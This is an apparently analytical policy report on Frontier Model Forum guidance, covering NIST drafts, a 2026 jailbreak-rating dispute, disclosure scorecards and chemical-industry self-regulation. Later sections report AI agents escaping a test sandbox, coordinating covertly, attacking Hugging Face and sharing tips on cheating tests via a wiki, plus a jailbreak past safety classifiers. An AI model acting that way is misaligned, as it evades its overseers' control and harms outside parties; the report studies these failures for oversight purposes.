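US guidance on the misuse of AI models allows a closer comparison, because NIST published drafts before and after the Frontier Model Forum asked for specific changes. The first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST, 2024) appeared in July 2024. The Frontier Model Forum (2024) replied on September 9 with four main requests, and the second draft (NIST, 2025) came out the following January. NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

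| The Forum's request | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Say explicitly whether the guidance uses marginal risk | Compares a model with other tools available to the attacker, but doesn't call this marginal risk | Applies to the "additional or novel misuse risk" that a model introduces, and calls this marginal risk |
| Explain what counts as relevant outside expertise | Recommends experts "with relevant expertise and responsibilities" | Lists useful fields for chemical and biological risks, including scientific research, biosecurity and law enforcement |
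| Put more emphasis on the dangers of disclosing test details | Recommends as much detail as is safe for the public | Keeps this advice and adds that some documents may be suitable only for national security authorities |
| Distinguish AI models from AI systems | Mentions both without explaining the difference | Recommends testing a model both alone and inside a larger system, but has no separate definition of a system |

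The clearest case of adoption is the first request, where the Forum asked for an explicit reference to marginal risk and NIST added one. NIST went further than the Forum had suggested by applying marginal risk to the whole document, which also covers sexual images of children and fake intimate images of real people. The Forum had warned in a footnote that absolute risk might be a better measure for some harms to society, such as bias, where it matters whether a system is biased at all.

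The change could make a practical difference, because NIST tells developers to compare a model with the tools that attackers already have, including "existing models", and this is the lenient baseline, which can lead to "risk creep". But NIST's first draft included existing models in the comparison before the Forum commented, so the Forum got the name it wanted for an approach that NIST had already largely chosen.

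The other three requests had weaker effects. The first draft already limited public disclosure for safety reasons and recommended documenting only a representative subset of the test data, much as the Forum had proposed. The Forum had emphasised biologists with laboratory experience, while NIST's list of experts is broader and includes people who know about crime and national security.

The Forum also shares the credit with others. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* attributes the improvements to feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. The AI Alliance, a rival industry group that Meta and IBM launched, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The AI Alliance had urged NIST in its own comment to build on the Forum's best practices for safety evaluations, so the Forum's brief reached the agency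 by more than one route. But when NIST introduced the concept of marginal risk in the second draft, it cited another government agency and an academic paper. None of the draft's 111 endnotes cites the Forum, although several cite documents from its members.

Some of the most significant changes weren't in the Forum's comment at all:

- In the first draft, NIST told developers to rely on outside red teams that were "meaningfully independent". In the second, independence became one of several factors to consider.
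- NIST originally recommended that developers define a threshold of unacceptable risk for each threat. The second draft recommends matching safeguards to a model's expected abilities.
- If a developer couldn't manage a risk adequately, the first draft's options were to modify, delay or cancel the release. The second draft mentions only modifying or delaying it.
- NIST dropped a recommendation to share information with independent recipients who could publicly disclose a developer's failings.

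All four changes give developers more freedom. Someone else may have asked for them, or NIST's staff may have decided that the first draft was too rigid. Comments to NIST are subject to release, so a researcher could look for matching requests. Other changes were more demanding. For example, NIST's advice on reporting channels had covered only employees and contractors, and the second draft extended it to the public. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), a civil liberties group, called the second draft "a marked improvement", so the revision also pleased at least one group outside industry.

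NIST adopted one of the Forum's requests and parts of others, but the evidence doesn't show that the Forum's comment was decisive. The guidance is still a voluntary draft.

### Industry custom in negligence cases

A Forum brief could also have legal effects even if no official adopts it. In a US negligence case, the plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Courts often look at what other companies in the industry do, and both sides can use this evidence.

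The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. In March 1928 two tugs, including the T.J. Hooper, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when two of the barges sank in a storm with their cargoes. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Other tugs that heard the forecast had taken shelter, and the court thought the two tugs' captains would have done the same if they had heard it. The tugs' owners could reply that most companies didn't supply radios, so they had been no more careless than their competitors.

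Judge Learned Hand rejected this defence. He accepted that reasonable care is usually common practice, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts have the final say on what care requires. A radio was cheap and could prevent a disaster, so the owners were at fault for not having one.

American courts still broadly follow this approach. Complying with industry custom is evidence that a company took reasonable care, but a jury can decide that the custom was too lax. Ignoring a custom is evidence of negligence, but not proof. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant in New York was badly cut when a glass shower door broke. The state's highest court held that the jury could consider evidence that landlords commonly used safer glass. Medicine is a partial exception, because courts have traditionally given much more weight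 to the profession's own standards.

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers and the hospital sues the developer. The developer could show that it followed the Forum's July 2024 brief by testing both the model and the finished product. The hospital could answer, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, that the whole industry had neglected a cheap safeguard. If the developer had tested only the model, the hospital could use the brief against it, because the Forum calls testing both "essential". The hospital would still have to prove that the failure caused its losses, which could be difficult because a criminal was also responsible.

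A brief is also imperfect evidence of custom. It shows what the Forum recommends, while a court would want to know what companies do. The Forum's soft wording further weakens the evidence, because a developer can hardly breach a recommendation to "consider" measuring something. Companies may have a legal reason to prefer such wording, since an injured person could more easily use a firm recommendation in court.

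This makes industry guidance less powerful in a negligence case than under Ball's proposal for private regulators, where a certificate would protect a developer from many lawsuits. No US court appears to have decided whether following a Forum brief amounts to reasonable care, so there is no evidence yet of guidance entering law this way.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, could soon produce another set of standards. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the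 companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Of the six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were on the Forum's membership list in May, but Nvidia and SpaceX were not. Two Forum members, Amazon and Microsoft, are not among the six. The Forum therefore can't speak for all six, though its reports on safeguards and outside assessments would be an obvious starting point for anyone who had to write standards quickly.

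The White House task force set the deadlines, but that doesn't show who is drafting the standards. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so if they also draft the standards, they will have chosen both who audits them and what they are audited against. If CAISI or another public body drafts them, the arrangement will be closer to industry advice under public supervision. There are no standards yet to compare with the Forum's guidance.

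## The 2026 dispute over how to rate jailbreaks

In June 2026 the US government objected to a jailbreak, a technique for getting past an AI model's safeguards, and its response led Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor, but the two sides had no agreed way to measure its severity. Five months later the Frontier Model Forum published a method for rating jailbreaks.

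### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for cyber defence, through Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with dangerous hacking.

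Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that he was worried about every company's frontier models. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

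The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. A letter shortly after 5 p.m. then required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the US or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening. When Dario Amodei called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about this consequence, Lutnick replied that it was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*.

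Accounts of that day differ. The White House adviser David Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks also accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that officials had given no earlier sign that they considered the model a security threat.

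Officials may have had other reasons to act. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models, although Sacks denied any connection. The National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly pushed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having used the jailbreak, but Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had for this. The order is therefore poor evidence of how serious officials thought the jailbreak was in itself.

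### Two views of the same finding

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, said the technique had turned up "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" that other public models could find without any bypass. The company later reported that, in tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and another developer's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same.

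Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot to gain from the result, but outside experts supported the company. Axios reported that cybersecurity specialists had written an open letter to the administration saying that other leading models had the same issue. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) reports that the chief executive of a cybersecurity company said the research was defensive and "not a jailbreak".

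The company also argued that Amazon had breached only the "safety margin". This margin consists of the many probably harmless requests that Fable 5's classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. A developer that sets a wider margin will probably see more breaches, most of them harmless. A regulator that treated every breach alike would penalise the more cautious developer.

The administration was focused on the model behind the safeguards. Nolan reports that an official said other companies' models didn't pose the same risk because they weren't more capable than Mythos. There is a reasonable argument for this view. Fable 5 was in effect Mythos 5 behind a barrier, and anyone who found a small gap in the barrier had a reason to look for a larger one, so even a gap that exposed nothing dangerous was a cause for concern.

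A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, and that CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more routine programming. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts may be true, because strong safeguards can have a gap that officials still want closed. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

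### From Anthropic's draft to the Forum's scale

According to Herrera and Nolan, Politico reported during the talks that a deal would have Anthropic and the government jointly develop a way to judge future jailbreaks. In the end, the companies did most of the drafting. On June 30 Anthropic outlined a rating scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published a fuller draft within days, crediting feedback from its industry partners and the government.

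In November the Forum released Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats. By then OpenAI, which Anthropic hadn't named as a partner in the summer, also publicly supported the work. OpenAI had its own reason to want a predictable standard, because the release of GPT-5.6 had been on hold during Anthropic's dispute with the government.

Anthropic compared its proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, made the same comparison for Version 1.0. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomed the labs' move and said that people who manage software vulnerabilities had reached the same conclusion years earlier. The Frontier Model Forum argues that without a common method, organisations may rate the same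 jailbreak differently and spend time on minor ones before dangerous ones.

The categories in the two versions correspond one for one, and three have new names. The descriptions below follow Anthropic's June and July posts.

| July draft | Version 1.0 | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with existing tools | The jailbreak produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
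| Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

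The first two categories measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve expertise. Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, so a jailbreak that helps only novices scores lower than one that helps professionals. Ease of weaponization concerns skill at using AI models. A jailbreak might be very hard to operate and still give an expert hacker something new.

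Under the July draft, an assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor can raise the resulting level but not lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it, such as that nobody can fix the jailbreak soon or that it becomes more dangerous when combined with others.

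This is a good rule because it stops a developer from adding up an embarrassing score and then explaining it away. But it does little at the first step, where a capability gain of zero ends the scoring and makes the jailbreak CJS-0, or "informational". A jailbreak that was public, worked on the first try and applied to dozens of tasks would still get the lowest rating if attackers could already do all those tasks. Judging what attackers can already do is therefore the most important decision in the scale.

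### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. It imagines someone jailbreaking a model at different times to find the flaw.

In the first two versions of the example, it is December 2021 and no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The jailbreak gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, so it rates as more severe. The draft also lets assessors raise the rating for a newly found critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak used to find it is narrow or unreliable.

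In the third version, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw. Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in each version, but Anthropic writes that "the level changes because the baseline moved".

CVSS handles time differently. It gives a software flaw a base score that describes the flaw itself, and accounts for current threats separately. Log4Shell's base score is still 10 out of 10. CVSS rates flaws, whereas the jailbreak scale rates ways of getting a model to find them, but the CVSS approach shows that a severity score doesn't have to fall to zero when circumstances change.

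By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would probably rate at or near zero, since Anthropic found in tests that several other models could do the same work. Anthropic had made this argument to the government before it published the scale, and the scale would have supported its position. That doesn't make the scale wrong, because the Forum had already recommended two years earlier that marginal risk be considered, and it would be absurd to withdraw a model today for finding Log4Shell.

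### What a moving baseline means for a regulator

A regulator's order to withdraw a model makes the public safer only if attackers can't get the same help from another model. Otherwise, it mostly hurts ordinary customers and the security teams that were using the model to fix their software. Anthropic warned that applying the standard behind the June order to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every safeguard in the industry has some weakness. A moving baseline lets officials ignore minor breaches and concentrate on the few that give attackers new abilities.

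But developers move the baseline themselves whenever they release a model. Suppose that in January a jailbreak makes Company A's model find a kind of flaw that no other tool can find, so the jailbreak gets a high rating. In March, Company B releases a model that will find the same flaws for anyone who asks. The rating of A's jailbreak falls to zero, although A has fixed nothing. B's model gets no rating because nobody needs a jailbreak to use it this way. Attackers now have more help than in January, but the scale gives the regulator less reason to act.

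A defender of the scale could rightly answer that the regulator should now be dealing with B's model instead of A's jailbreak. But then officials need a way to judge models as well as a scale for jailbreaks. Otherwise the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2025 will not appear in any rating.

The comparison also requires somebody to choose the rival models and test them properly, and the developer has a strong incentive to find one that can match its own. In June the officials had roughly a day between Jassy's warning and the order, while Anthropic had more than two weeks before it published its detailed results. A regulator that wanted to use the scale in an emergency would need its own up-to-date record of what other models can do.

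Regulators could reduce the problem by asking for two ratings, one for what the jailbreak lets someone do and one for what it adds to existing tools. Only the second would fall as other models caught up. A jailbreak that scored high on the first and low on the second would justify examining the whole market rather than withdrawing one company's model.

### Amazon's several roles

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. It also sells access to Claude through its cloud business, was one of Glasswing's first partners and belongs to the Forum. Amazon supplied the report that set off the dispute, helped Anthropic draft the scale and then contributed to Version 1.0.

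These interests conflict. As an investor and a seller of Claude, Amazon stood to lose when the models went offline. As a developer of rival models it might have gained, and as a cloud provider with government customers it had a reason to be seen reporting a risk. The likely damage to its investment suggests that its concern was sincere, but only weakly, because Jassy may not have expected officials to respond so drastically. Amazon says it doesn't discuss the details of its conversations with governments.

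Amazon later helped to write a scale on which its own finding would probably rate very low. It may never have thought the finding was severe, since Jassy had told Bessent that the problem extended to all frontier models. In the Frontier Model Forum's announcement, an Amazon security executive praises the scale as "evidence-based", but the Forum doesn't mention the June order or Amazon's part in it. A reader of the scale who hadn't followed the news would not learn that two of the companies behind it had been on opposite sides of the dispute.

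### Who settles a disagreement

The July draft doesn't name anyone to resolve disputes over a rating. Anthropic reviews the jailbreaks of Fable 5 that outside researchers send it, so it assesses failures of its own product. Researchers also have an interest in the rating, because a severe finding brings them more credit than a trivial one. Many ratings could be disputed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four frontier models.

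The Frontier Model Forum plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. Testing for agreement will help find vague wording, but it can't show that the baseline is right, because assessors who all compare a jailbreak with the same rival models may agree and still understate the danger.

Anyone can comment on Version 1.0 by email until December 21, 2026, which makes it more open than the Forum's brief on agent security. The Forum will review the comments "in consultation with our members" and incorporate into the next version whatever it considers relevant. The members will therefore help decide which criticisms of their own scale to accept. In its announcement, the Forum promises neither a written reply to each objector nor an appeal, both of which ANSI requires of the standards bodies it accredits.

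No government body appears to have adopted either version. The White House finalised its own voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but hadn't published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The AI Now Institute says only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Google, can see the details. Outsiders therefore can't check whether officials now judge jailbreaks the way the companies propose.

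*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government write the scale instead. Within six months, NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities. The levels would apply to models, which is closer to how officials saw the problem in June.

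Anthropic said in its June statement that officials should also be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It later said it hoped the industry's rating scale would help form the basis of rules for every developer. A legislature that based rules on the scale would have to decide whether to keep the moving baseline. Even without a law, the scale could shape the next dispute, because a developer can now ask officials to start with what other models can already do.

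## Whether developers follow the practices they publish

A scale for rating jailbreaks helps officials only if developers report the jailbreaks they find and rate them honestly. Most of the Frontier Model Forum's other guidance also depends on its members' conduct. The Forum's publications list includes no report on whether members follow its advice, so outsiders have had to check for themselves.

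### Scores based on public documents

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into a scoring rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%.

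Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They probably do guard their weights but publish little about how. Wang and colleagues could only give credit for public evidence, so a company that did the work without publishing anything about it scored the same as one that did nothing. A high score can also be misleading. OpenAI scored highest less than a year before its agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems.

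Some of the promises were also very easy to keep. One was to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards, and setting up the Frontier Model Forum was enough for its founders to meet that promise.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators. Each indicator is a kind of information a company could publish about how it builds, tests or distributes its main model. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier.

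| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Forum members Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI; also Alibaba and DeepSeek | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Wan and colleagues didn't score Microsoft, the Forum's sixth member. They suggest that the other five want to avoid a bad ranking but have little reason to aim for a very good one. That is plausible, although Alibaba and DeepSeek were in the same group without belonging to the Forum. All five members scored lower than in 2024, with drops ranging from 2 points for Amazon to 29 for Meta. The researchers had rewritten the indicators, which may explain part of the fall. They also had to collect Anthropic's information themselves, and companies that submit their own reports tend to score higher.

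In July 2024 the Forum warned about test questions leaking into training data. More than a year later, Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. The companies may well check for this privately, but readers of their published results can't tell whether they do.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria for managing risk. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

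The Forum's members did much better in METR's comparison because METR only recorded whether a policy contained an element. The 65 criteria test how good each element is, against an ideal that no company had promised to meet. Graders also disagree. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, had given Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. An official could reasonably rely on the finding that every framework has large gaps, but not on the ranking of the companies.

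A company can also avoid breaking a promise by weakening it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a 2026 finding by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades nine leading AI companies. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. A study that compared each company only with its current framework would miss these changes.

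None of these scorers could observe a company's work directly. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has come closer by comparing specific releases with specific promises. According to Fortune (2026), the group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had launched a model with a high cybersecurity risk without following its own safety commitments, which California law now makes binding. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group complained again in September, claiming that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. Both claims are accusations, not findings, but someone with access to OpenAI's records could settle them, unlike a score of 18%.

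### Two incidents and the advice on reporting

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and get online. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

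- **May 12.** During a training run, an agent left the first known note for other agents on an internal software service. The Frontier Model Forum published its brief on incident reporting the same day.
- **Late May.** An OpenAI team noticed an agent using this improvised message board and getting forbidden internet access.
- **July 5.** After the agents' activity knocked out the software service, OpenAI opened a security incident, fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing.
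- **July 10 to 12.** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **July 16.** Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the attack itself, announced it publicly without knowing who was responsible.
- **July 19 to 21.** An alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the attack on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.
- **August 26.** OpenAI published a full technical report.

OpenAI reported the attack quickly once it knew what had happened. Staying silent would have been difficult after Hugging Face's announcement, but a company that wanted to delay could have spent weeks investigating first.

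In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum warned that tight deadlines can produce unreliable reports if they are set as though a company has already found the cause. OpenAI's first account, in July, did need revising. It described models single-mindedly looking for the solution to a test (OpenAI, 2026). By August the company had found that most of the agents already had the answer and were trying to satisfy a further check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. The July account was still useful, because other companies could learn from it what such models could do. A law could similarly require a short notice first and an explanation later, which would largely meet the Forum's objection.

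OpenAI handled the earlier warning signs badly. The leaders who dealt with the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, though another team had seen activity on it more than a month earlier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* had recommended in July 2024 that companies regularly test their response plans and make sure incidents reach the right people promptly. OpenAI did have written plans, including sections of its *Frontier Governance Framework* on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. But it concedes that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the break-in. This case, which OpenAI itself described, is the best-documented example of a Forum member falling short of the Forum's advice.

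*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes a second incident, which began before the first but became public later. Agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant site for programmers, to swap tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests, and made more than 15,000 edits. The site's moderators began deleting the pages in June. Outside researchers came across the activity in late August, and OpenAI confirmed it in early September, after Reuters reported it.

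It isn't clear how long OpenAI had known about the activity on the wiki. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had been aware of the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but didn't say when it learned of the activity. The researchers noticed that the edits stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site, which suggests that somebody at the company knew by then. According to Reuters, OpenAI said the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and that the company had disclosed relevant incidents.

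The Frontier Model Forum recommends that sharing near misses be voluntary, which would have allowed this silence. The agents wrote on a neglected website and hurt nobody, so the episode would probably have fallen below most thresholds for a formal report. But it was a valuable warning, because agents in the Hugging Face attack coordinated in much the same way. OpenAI could have told other developers about it through the Forum's private channel, which covers model autonomy, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

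Laws didn't do much better. KQED explains that California's law didn't require a report even of the Hugging Face attack, because it covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, notes that the EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that the wiki incident doesn't fit clearly into either category. The European Commission still confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. After the July attack, two members of Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases. Nolan reports that one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer. If OpenAI reported to the Commission before the press coverage, that would be decent evidence that a legal duty gets companies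 to disclose information they would otherwise withhold.

OpenAI defended itself by saying that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing misalignment incidents. The Forum, which OpenAI co-founded, had published a brief on incident reporting less than four months earlier. OpenAI was still right in a sense, because the brief recommended precise definitions without supplying any. A company could learn from it that it needed a threshold, but not whether 15,000 edits to somebody else's website would exceed that threshold.

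On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. This is more than most developers have disclosed, but the framework is voluntary.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, and its attorney general thinks the company has left a lot out of its disclosures. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also says that the company answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was working on the problem, which it said "every major AI lab" faced. The state hasn't proved its allegations, and many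 of the incidents may have been trivial.

OpenAI's reply has some force. When KQED examined the subject in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed that a model had escaped containment. The others may have had no such failures or not disclosed them. Public bodies have accidents too. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on its own testing, during which an agent invented identities and tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Under voluntary reporting, the organisations that disclose most can look like the worst offenders, which gives the others a reason to disclose less.

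### Safeguards during the break-in

The Frontier Model Forum published its brief on security for AI agents on June 3, about five weeks before the attack. OpenAI's account is detailed enough to compare with the brief.

| Practice in the Forum's brief | OpenAI's tests in July |
|---|---|
| Isolate agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment | In place, but agents got out through unknown flaws in a software service that they could reach from inside |
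| Give agents only the access they need | Partly in place: agents had no direct internet access, but the software service did |
| Monitor for unusual behaviour | OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but didn't run them on these tests |
| Have a person confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions | OpenAI describes no such step, and its automated reviewer was off |
| Keep logs that support an investigation, where appropriate | OpenAI could reconstruct events in detail afterwards |

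OpenAI said in July that it had intentionally tested the models without the safeguards used in its public products, to measure the models' full hacking ability. That is a good reason to switch off the filters that make a model refuse to hack, but not to leave out monitoring, because a monitor can watch a model without making it perform worse on the test.

The missing monitors probably mattered a great deal. OpenAI later ran its current monitoring system on records from the incident and concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. In another test, the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI ran both checks itself and with hindsight, but the results are easier to believe because they are embarrassing for the company.

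OpenAI could fairly say that the Frontier Model Forum's June brief wasn't written for this situation. The Forum was mostly concerned with outsiders who trick a customer's agent, for example by hiding instructions in an email, and noted only that its advice might also help when an agent misbehaves without an attacker. It assigned sandboxing and monitoring to the "deployers" who offer agents to users, and didn't discuss a developer testing its own unreleased model with the usual protections off. In its 2024 security brief, which fits better, the Forum told developers to layer their defences so that the failure of one wouldn't compromise the whole system, but in July flaws in a single shared service opened a route to the internet.

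So OpenAI followed some of the published advice, and the rest would have helped if the company had applied it to internal tests. This suggests that the guidance is useful but that a member firm may not follow it everywhere. In June, a developer could truthfully have told an official that it used sandboxes and reasoning monitors, and the official would have had no reason to ask which tests ran without them.

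Outsiders have confirmed only part of this story. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated how the agents behaved, and METR took no payment for the work. But OpenAI set the terms of the review, which concentrated on July 7 to July 13. Moody quotes METR as saying that OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope. The investigators had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. David Krueger, a Montreal professor, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on a company's goodwill for future access.

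OpenAI has since changed its rules to require monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever models at or above a certain capability use tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These rules are sensible and more specific than anything in the Forum's brief, but nobody outside the company is responsible for checking that it follows them.

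### Responsible Care

Chemical companies made similar promises after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984 and public trust in the industry collapsed. In 1988 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to accept codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. For more than a decade, the association didn't require independent inspections or set explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

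Researchers could test this programme in a way that nobody can yet test AI guidance, because US law requires industrial plants to report their toxic emissions each year. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used reports from 1987 to 1996 to compare each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers to begin with. The whole industry got cleaner over the decade, but members improved more slowly than non-members.

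The simplest explanation for the slow progress is that membership let poor performers share the reputation of good ones. Outsiders saw the same logo on every member and had trouble telling them apart. The slow progress could also reflect who joined, since a company with old, dirty plants might have improved slowly with or without the programme.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to deal with this problem in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, weighted air pollution by toxicity, and used statistical methods to account for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of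 normal progress.

The estimate depends on how well the researchers modelled the decision to join, but two studies with different methods found that members did worse. At the least, neither study found evidence that Responsible Care reduced pollution in those years.

The programme seems to have worked much better for accidents. In a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident at a plant by about 69%. One possible reason is that companies had their own reasons to follow the codes' safety advice. An explosion destroys the company's own property and makes the news, while much of the harm from slow pollution falls on other people, who may never trace it to a particular plant.

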